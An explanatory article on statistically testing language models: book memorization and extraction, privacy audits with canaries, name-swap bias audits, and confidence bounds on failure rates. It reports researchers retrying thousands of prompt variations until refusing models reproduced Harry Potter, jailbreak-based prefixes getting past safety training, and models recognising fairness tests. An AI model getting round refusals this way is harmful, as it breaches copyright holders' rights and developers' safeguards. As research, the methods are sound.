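Testing random samples of the training data can miss text that a model has memorized almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages they sampled at random from the collection, but it had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

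To find such books, the researchers moved a 100-token window through each one, ten characters at a time, and calculated $q$ for the last 50 tokens at each position. They counted a passage as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%, then measured the share of the book's characters that were in at least one extracted passage. Because the denominator is now a particular book, this share is closer to what a copyright court needs to know. The table gives the share at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who sued Meta.

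| Model | Book | $q \ge$ 1% | $q \ge$ 10% | $q \ge$ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

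The length of the prompt also affects how much text a tester can extract. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800. A tester who used only the standard 50 tokens would have reported that the model had not memorized most of the book.

A high share doesn't by itself mean that someone without the book could extract it, because the test keeps prompting the model with text from the book. So for *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output. They used a deterministic search for high-probability text and automatically inserted the chapter headings. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

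Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried up to 10,000 random variations of the instruction, stopping when one worked. They had no token probabilities, so they measured the text the models produced. To exclude coincidental matches, they counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

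| Model | Share of book extracted | Variations before the model complied | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings tuned separately for each model, so the comparison would not meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for attack success rates. The book was also an extreme case. In most of their experiments with other books, Ahmed and colleagues extracted no more than 10%.

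A reader could mistake GPT-4.1's 4.0% for evidence of safety. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the test never reached the other chapters. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text. Sometimes the model complied with a request it had earlier refused. The 4.0% therefore measures how much text one procedure extracted, and the model may have memorized much more.

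The count also depends on what qualifies as a copy under the rule. GPT-4.1 produced no qualifying passage from *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. Those scenes could matter in a copyright case even though they don't count as extraction.

### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A match can also be a false positive. Any capable model can finish a common phrase, and it will sometimes guess an ending of only ten tokens correctly without having seen the passage. Both book studies checked for this with books published after the models' training. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nothing from theirs. In one of the books Cooper and colleagues used, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

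Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this check into a statistical test. The tester collects control passages that the model cannot have seen but that otherwise resemble the passages under test, such as Wikipedia articles written after training ended. Every passage gets a score, usually its probability of being generated. If there are $N$ controls, the test gives a candidate passage the value

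$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

With 99 controls, a candidate that outscores all of them gets $\hat{p} = 0.01$. If the model had not been trained on the candidate either, each of the 100 places in the ranking would be equally likely, and the candidate would come first 1% of the time. Claiming memorization only when $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.01 therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 controls. The guarantee applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 passages that were not in the training data at the 1% level should expect up to 50 false claims.

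OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from that data when the ending was ten tokens long. It also completed 1.84% of Wikipedia passages outside its training data, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

For longer endings, the controls can make the test far more sensitive. When Cooper and colleagues compared whole books with matched unseen ones, the threshold for 50-token endings from Llama 3.1 70B fell to between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. The 0.1% threshold in the earlier book study was therefore very cautious. A passage with $q = 10^{-20}$ can count as memorized even though nobody could expect to sample it, so Cooper and colleagues call a memorized passage "extractable" only if a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it.

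The method's reliability depends on the controls. If newer Wikipedia articles cover less predictable subjects than older ones, the older ones will score higher even without memorization. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized, because another prompt might have raised its score.

### Canaries and privacy audits

A developer can obtain matched controls by planting text before training. The tester creates many distinctive records, called *canaries*, such as sentences containing random numbers, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the training data. The canaries left out are ideal controls because only chance determined which ones went in. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) credits the idea to Carlini and colleagues, who used canaries to measure unintended memorization.

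Privacy audits use canaries to check a promise called *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. For a training procedure $M$, any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the record has no effect. Practical versions add a small allowance, $\delta$, which the calculations below leave out. Developers usually get the guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding noise during training. The code may contain mistakes, so auditors test whether the trained model meets the guarantee.

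Earlier audits trained a model many times, with and without a canary, which takes too much computation for a large model. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues proposed an audit that needs only one training run. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) and other recent papers build on this procedure. After training, the auditor scores every canary, usually by how well the model predicts it. The auditor guesses that the best-predicted canaries were in the training data and the worst-predicted ones were not, and may skip the rest.

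If the training satisfies the promise, no method of guessing can be right with probability greater than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This limit is 50% for $\varepsilon = 0$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% for $\varepsilon = 3$. Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. An exact binomial calculation gives a true accuracy of at least about 72% at 95% confidence, which is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.95. If the developer promised $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the audit shows at 95% confidence that the promise is false. The auditor doesn't need to know how the information leaked or whether a better guesser exists.

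If the auditor gets 50 out of 100 guesses right, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is zero. This result is consistent with both perfect privacy and severe leakage that the guesser failed to detect. More guesses would give a more precise estimate of this guesser's accuracy, but they wouldn't rule out a better guesser. An upper limit on leakage requires a mathematical proof about the training procedure and confidence that the code follows that procedure.

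The number of guesses also limits how much leakage an audit can prove. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.5. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that using a single training run can loosen the bound further.

The choice of canaries also affects the result. In one experiment, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) used 500 deliberately mislabelled images as canaries. The defence under test filtered out about 75% of them, and the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ fell substantially. This suggests that the defence helps protect mislabelled images, but an ordinary private record might pass through such a filter and still leak. The experiment also tried every combination of "in" and "out" guesses and reported the highest bound. Reporting the highest of many bounds makes an audit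 more likely to overstate leakage, unless the auditor corrects for the search.

When an audit finds no leakage, auditors can check whether it could have detected any by running it on a model trained without privacy protection. *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?* (2023) repeated its audit 50 times for each of three training methods, one of them unprotected. The guessing attacks were "impotent" against all three. Because the audit found no leakage even in the unprotected model, finding none in the other two was no evidence that their protection worked.

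## Testing for biased treatment

Biased treatment usually can't be confirmed from a single output, whereas anyone with the book can confirm that a model has reproduced a page of *Harry Potter*. If a hiring model rejects an applicant called Lakisha, the rejection may be fair. It is biased if the same application would have had a better chance under the name Emily, so a tester has to estimate the acceptance rate under each name and compare the two.

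Testers can recognize some biased outputs without comparing them with others. If a model writes that members of an ethnic group are lazy, that is a failure regardless of who asked, and testers can count it like any other. They need comparisons when each output looks acceptable on its own.

Models sample their responses, so even a pair of outputs is hard to interpret. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, tests whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. One example is a request for 5 project ideas for "ECE". ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix depended on which of two names the user had. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the mix the same for both names.

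Suppose that ChatGPT suggests education projects with probability $a$ to a user with a woman's name and $b$ to a user with a man's name. If a tester draws one response for each, the woman gets education and the man engineering with probability $a(1-b)$. The opposite happens with probability $b(1-a)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between the two rates:

$$a(1-b)-b(1-a)=a-b$$

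If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of all pairs will look like a sexist stereotype even though the name has no effect. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

### Designing matched prompts

A matched-prompt test starts from templates, such as résumés with the name left blank. The tester fills the blank with names typical of different groups and sends each version to the model. The method comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious applications, and applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

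Every group has to appear with the same templates, because differences between templates can otherwise look like bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, their schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under one wording, the models rated Black applicants 3.01 out of 5 on average and white applicants 3.43. When the researchers reassigned the names with equal quotas for every application, the averages were 3.23 for Black applicants and 3.17 for white applicants.

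Names also signal more than ethnicity or sex. Eloundou and colleagues note that language models associate names with religion and age, and Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from social class. If a model treats applicants called Lakisha worse than applicants called Emily, the Lakishas are disadvantaged whether the model is reacting to race or to class. But a tester who wants to show that race is the cause needs names that differ in class within each ethnic group, or another marker, such as an explicit statement of ethnicity. Using many names also prevents one odd name from deciding the result. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names and repeated the analysis leaving out one pair at a time. No main result changed by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

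A name may also be too weak a signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research showing that the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity. A model can therefore pass a name test and still treat people differently because of how they write.

Any edit to a prompt can change the response, even one unrelated to a person's group. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing a sentence instead changed it 14.1% of the time. The 14.9% alone is therefore not evidence of sensitivity to gender. A tester who reports how often answers change needs a paraphrase baseline with edits of similar length. Against such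 a baseline, the paper still found a small but clear gender bias when models classified occupations from biographies.

Random changes tend to cancel out if the tester measures their direction, for example by counting how many more applications the model accepts from men than from women.

The tester also has to choose how many responses to draw for each prompt. If changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model still answers "yes" both times at temperature zero, but a product that samples its responses would reject ten more applicants in every hundred. Drawing repeated samples or reading the token probabilities would reveal the shift. However, one response to each of 100 résumés is more informative than 100 responses to one résumé, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts.

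Finally, a model may recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal ranks for identical applications don't show how models rank applications that differ, as they do in real hiring. The researchers therefore also built a disguised version, in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list.

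### How many responses a comparison needs

A difference between two rates is harder to measure than either rate alone, because both estimates contain random error. Testers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% *power*, which means that the test will detect a difference of the chosen size in 80% of repeated tests. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none (two-sided 5% significance). If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the responses are independent, the number of responses per group is approximately

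$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Telling a rate of 50% from a rate of 52% takes about 9,800 responses per group. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500, even though one rate is double the other. With samples of that size, the tester expects about 24 failures in one group and 47 in the other. When failures are rare, detecting a doubling always takes roughly this many of them, so telling one in 100,000 from two in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million responses per group.

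Pairing can reduce these numbers. If the tester sends each application once under each name, the pairs in which both versions get the same decision don't affect the estimated difference. Only *discordant* pairs do, in which one name succeeds and the other fails. If $d$ is the difference in rates and $\psi$ is the share of discordant pairs, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-d^2)}{d^2}$$

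Suppose a model accepts 50% of applications under one set of names and 52% under the other, and 10% of pairs receive different decisions. The tester needs about 1,950 pairs to detect the gap in acceptance rates, compared with 9,800 responses per group without pairing.

Pairing helps less with rare failures. Telling a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% rate takes about 7,800 pairs even in the best case, in which every prompt that fails under the first name also fails under the second. This can happen if failures come from a few prompts that fail every time. If every prompt has the same small chance of failing, a failure under one name doesn't help predict a failure under the other, and pairing barely reduces the number of tests needed.

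*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of fictitious candidates whose profiles differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. Each model decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs for 6,006 real job postings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, treated both candidates the same in about 94% of pairs. It invited only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap in favour of white names was $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.12 percentage points.

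McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two discordant counts:

$$\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}\approx 186$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation for this gap. The 95% interval, which accounts for each posting contributing four pairs, runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal is due to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training, and they tested only one older model.

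### Stereotypes in ordinary chats

Eloundou and colleagues studied what they call *first-person fairness*, or fairness towards the person using the chatbot rather than towards people it is used to evaluate, such as job applicants. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as though the users had different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The study covered six OpenAI models and 1.1 million distinct prompts, including some from 66 common tasks such as writing a story.

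For each prompt, the researchers generated responses for two random names from each group. GPT-4o then compared a response for one group with a response for the other and judged whether the difference would represent a harmful stereotype. When the researchers told it which response belonged to which group, it labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often did so even after they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o match each response to a group. They also ran every comparison in both orders.

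On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of response pairs for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. In responses from GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes. Chance alone would have produced equal numbers of both, so most of the stereotypes the grader found were a real effect of the name.

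These low rates are more convincing for gender than for race, because GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more closely for gender. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, based on 50 response pairs, compared with 0.67 for comparisons between Black and white names and 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. OpenAI also tested its own models, with its own grader, on private chats that outsiders can't check. Because the study changed only the name, it could not detect bias related to what different groups ask about or how they write.

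Even if such a bias affects many people, no individual user could detect it, since each sees only the response to their own name.

### Showing that a difference is small

Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between groups in the quality of responses. Such a result doesn't by itself show equal treatment, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. With 500 responses per group, a tester has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 52%. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference could run a smaller test.

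An *equivalence test* removes this incentive by requiring evidence that the difference is small. The tester chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would be unacceptable. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this rule for regulatory audits because it makes the company prove that it complies. A 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end, gives a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system whose difference equals the margin.

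The table applies a margin of two percentage points to three hypothetical results, with rates near 50% and independent responses.

| Responses per group | Observed difference | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Passes the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 point | −4.2 to 6.2 points | No | No |
| 50,000 | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 points | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 | 3 points | 2.5 to 3.5 points | Yes | No |

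With 500 responses per group, the test is inconclusive. With 50,000, a one-point difference is statistically significant but within the margin. Passing takes a large sample even when the model treats both groups identically. If both rates are 50%, the tester needs about 10,700 independent responses per group for an 80% chance of passing.

Lukk found that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran audited models for the same pattern in hiring, lending and triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They then tested for equivalence in hiring, with margins of 0.090 points on the five-point rating scale and 0.067 positions in the ranking, both taken from differences in Lukk's study.

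In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names. The 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the difference would be significant without the correction. The 90% interval ended at 0.084, just inside the margin. The models may therefore favour Black names slightly, but probably by less than in Lukk's study.

For the hiring rankings, the original data were consistent with a difference of up to 0.174 positions, far outside the margin. The researchers then collected more rankings, which reduced this limit to 0.052, and the test passed. They disclose that they decided to collect more after seeing the first result, so the pass is weaker evidence than one from a sample size fixed in advance. In lending and triage, the ranking tests were too small to detect or rule out a difference as large as the margin.

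Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known biases in the triage rankings to check whether their method could find them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish planted biases of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

Their result averages over five models, so it does not rule out bias in a particular one. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the study by Gao and colleagues. A margin taken from an earlier study also does not establish that smaller differences are harmless, because that depends on the decision and on how many people it affects.

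Rare failures need a much tighter margin. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to 0.1% of men and 0.3% of women, it would easily pass a large test with a margin of two percentage points, even though women would face three times the risk.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law provides a pass criterion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, a company that hires 50% of male applicants would need to hire at least 40% of female applicants to meet this threshold. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the EEOC, the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, discusses how existing requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

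The four-fifths rule is unstable when counts are small. If a tool selects five out of ten men and four out of ten women, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool passes. If it rejects one more woman, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the tool fails. Even if a tool has a 20% chance of selecting any applicant, whatever their group, a test with 50 applicants in each of two groups will produce a ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time. With 500 in each group, this falls to about 8%, and with 5,000 it almost never happens.

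Under the regulations, agencies may disregard a ratio below four-fifths if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. They may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above four-fifths if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. For example, selection rates of 50% and 42% satisfy the four-fifths rule, but with 10,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. US courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, and the two often lead to different conclusions.

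In a matched-prompt test, the tester can avoid small counts by generating more applications, but an audit of real hiring decisions is limited to the people who applied. Some groups will be small, especially combinations such as older Hispanic women. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and describes problems with existing fairness measures for such combinations.

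For generative models, the result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. The four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, so it is almost useless when nearly all outcomes are favourable. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another, the rates of acceptable answers are 99.9% and 99.8%. These easily pass the rule, even though the second group gets unacceptable answers twice as often.

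### Certifying bias over a set of prompts

Another approach treats a set of matched prompts as one trial. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, QuaCer-B, which the same team renamed LLMCert-B in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025). The tester starts with prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then adds the same randomly generated text to the start of each. An automated detector compares the model's responses and decides whether the set shows bias. The tester repeats this with new random text and calculates a confidence interval for the probability that a set is unbiased.

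The added text consists of random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or small changes to a jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model. The third kind requires access to the model's internals. The prompts exclude questions where it would be appropriate to answer differently for different groups, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent. According to the Siebel School's *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, an account from the researchers' university, the prompts came from two public data sets and tested for bias against women and African Americans.

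The interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact calculation for yes-or-no results. If the detector finds no bias in 50 independently drawn sets, the 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased set runs from about 93% to 100%. The model could therefore give biased responses to up to about 7% of such sets.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that several kinds of added text, especially those based on jailbreaks, easily got past the models' safety training. They also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its bias. Each certificate applies only to the chosen prompts and source of random text, and it describes average behaviour rather than the worst an attacker could achieve. It also depends on the detector. If the model samples its responses and the detector treats every unfavourable difference as bias, its count will include the kind of chance variation that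 Eloundou and colleagues removed by subtracting reverse stereotypes.

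## Bounding a failure rate from a fixed number of trials

A developer that finds no failures in 300 trials can rule out high failure rates, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Chaudhary and colleagues used for their bias certificates, calculates which rates the developer can rule out. It assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance, drew the trials independently from the population of interest and graded them correctly. Real tests often break these assumptions, which usually makes the true uncertainty larger than calculated.

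### When no trial fails

If every trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. A system with a 2% failure rate would get through 300 trials cleanly only about 0.2% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate of 2%. A system with a 0.1% rate would do so 74% of the time, so the same run is hardly any evidence against 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

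$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and usually credit it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about medical studies in which no patient suffers a complication.

| Trials, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | As a frequency |
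|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.000% | 1 in 101 |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 1 in 174 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1000% | 1 in 1,002 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01000% | 1 in 10,015 |

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% for the same bound takes only about 1.5 times as many, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. With no failures in 520 trials, the bound is 0.57% at 95% confidence and 0.88% at 99%.

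### When some trials fail

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If the tester sees $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the upper bound is the rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $k=0$, only the first term remains and the equation becomes the one for a clean run. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a paper on systems that pass questions from one language model to another, includes a proof that the solution is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) calculates it. For the painkiller assistant with three failures in 300 questions, the result is 2.6%.

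This bound is *one-sided*. It is only an upper limit on the true rate, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is above it. A *two-sided* interval also has a lower limit and splits the risk into 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher than the one-sided bound from the same data.

| Failures in 520 trials | Observed share | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
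| 0 | 0% | 0.57% | 0% to 0.71% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.91% | 0.005% to 1.07% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 1.48% | 0.12% to 1.68% |
| 10 | 1.92% | 3.24% | 0.93% to 3.51% |

A one-sided bound is enough when the only question is whether the rate might be too high. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, uses one to limit the share of attacks that a filter misses. It calculates the bound using only malicious examples that played no part in generating the filter's instructions. A two-sided interval is better for describing a rate, or for showing that a system fails at least some of the time. The tester should choose between them before seeing the results and report the choice.

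Readers can calculate a bound themselves if a developer publishes both the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with both numbers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, from which Kaur calculated a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, so each trial is a prompt with five chances to fail. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

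A trial can also be a single response to a fixed prompt, in which case the method bounds the per-query failure probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled the same prompt repeatedly at two temperatures. At 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower limit stayed at zero however many they drew. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. Because sampling can't raise the lower limit above zero until a failure appears, they also search for harmful responses directly and add up the probabilities the model assigns to them, which gives a lower limit with no sampling error.

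### What 95% confidence means

The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that the failure rate is below 0.57% after 520 trials without a failure. That probability also depends on how common high failure rates were to begin with.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 models with 300 trials each. Ten of the models never fail, and the other 990 have a true failure rate of 1%. Each of the 990 has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials, so about 49 of them do, along with the ten that never fail. These roughly 59 models all get an upper bound of 0.994%, but about 83% of them have a true rate above it. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because fewer than 5% of the 1,000 tests produced a bound that was too low.

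Anyone who wants a probability for the failure rate itself needs Bayes' theorem and a *prior*, meaning a probability distribution that describes what they believed before the test. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the rate then has a 95% probability of being below

$$1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

With no failures in 520 trials, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.573% on the failure rate, compared with 0.574% from the Clopper-Pearson method. Someone who accepts the prior can read the Bayesian bound the way people usually want to, as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.573%. But the uniform prior is a strange belief about a model that has had safety training, because it puts a 99% probability on a failure rate above 1% before any testing.

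The table shows the results for two other priors. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The confident prior corresponds to having already seen about 2,000 clean trials.

| Prior | 95% limit before the test | 95% limit after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 0.57% |
| Jeffreys | 99.4% | 0.37% |
| Confident | 0.150% | 0.119% |

The confident tester ends with by far the lowest limit but learned little from the test, because that low limit came almost entirely from the prior. This is legitimate if the prior reflects 2,000 comparable trials that really took place, but if it reflects only the developer's faith in its training methods, the 0.119% mostly restates that faith. A tester who reports a Bayesian limit should therefore also report the limit implied by the prior alone.

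### How far a clean run should move belief

Kaur avoids choosing a full prior by asking how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. Let $p_u$ be a rate that would make the system unsafe and $p_s$ a lower rate that would be acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. For a clean run of $n$ independent trials, it is

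$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The odds that the system is unsafe after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. A $\Lambda_0$ of 1 is no evidence, and a value near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

Kaur's main example uses 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. If the unsafe failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the ratio after 520 trials without a failure is $(0.999/0.9995)^{520}$, or 0.77. This lowers a 50% belief that the system is unsafe to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the belief falls from 50% to 7%. The acceptable rate is half the unsafe one in both cases, but the second result is stronger evidence because a system that fails once in 100 trials should produce about five failures in 520, while one that fails once in 1,000 would often produce none.

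Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the ratio to a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\bigl[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\bigr]}\ \approx\ \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}, \qquad r=\frac{p_s}{p_u}$$

These are Kaur's results when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Unsafe rate | Clean trials to halve the odds ($\tau=0.5$) | To cut them tenfold ($\tau=0.1$) | To cut them a hundredfold ($\tau=0.01$) |
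|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The threshold $\tau$ depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds. The regulator should approve the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 to 100 or lower, so $\tau$ is 0.01. Even at an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, meeting this threshold takes 915 prompts, which is more than AdvBench contains but would be easy to collect.

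The formula also gives the rarest failure that a test can say anything useful about. If the tester can afford at most $N_{\max}$ trials, a clean run can't reach the threshold when the unsafe rate is below

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 trials and a modest threshold of 0.5, this boundary is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failure rates below this boundary, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well.

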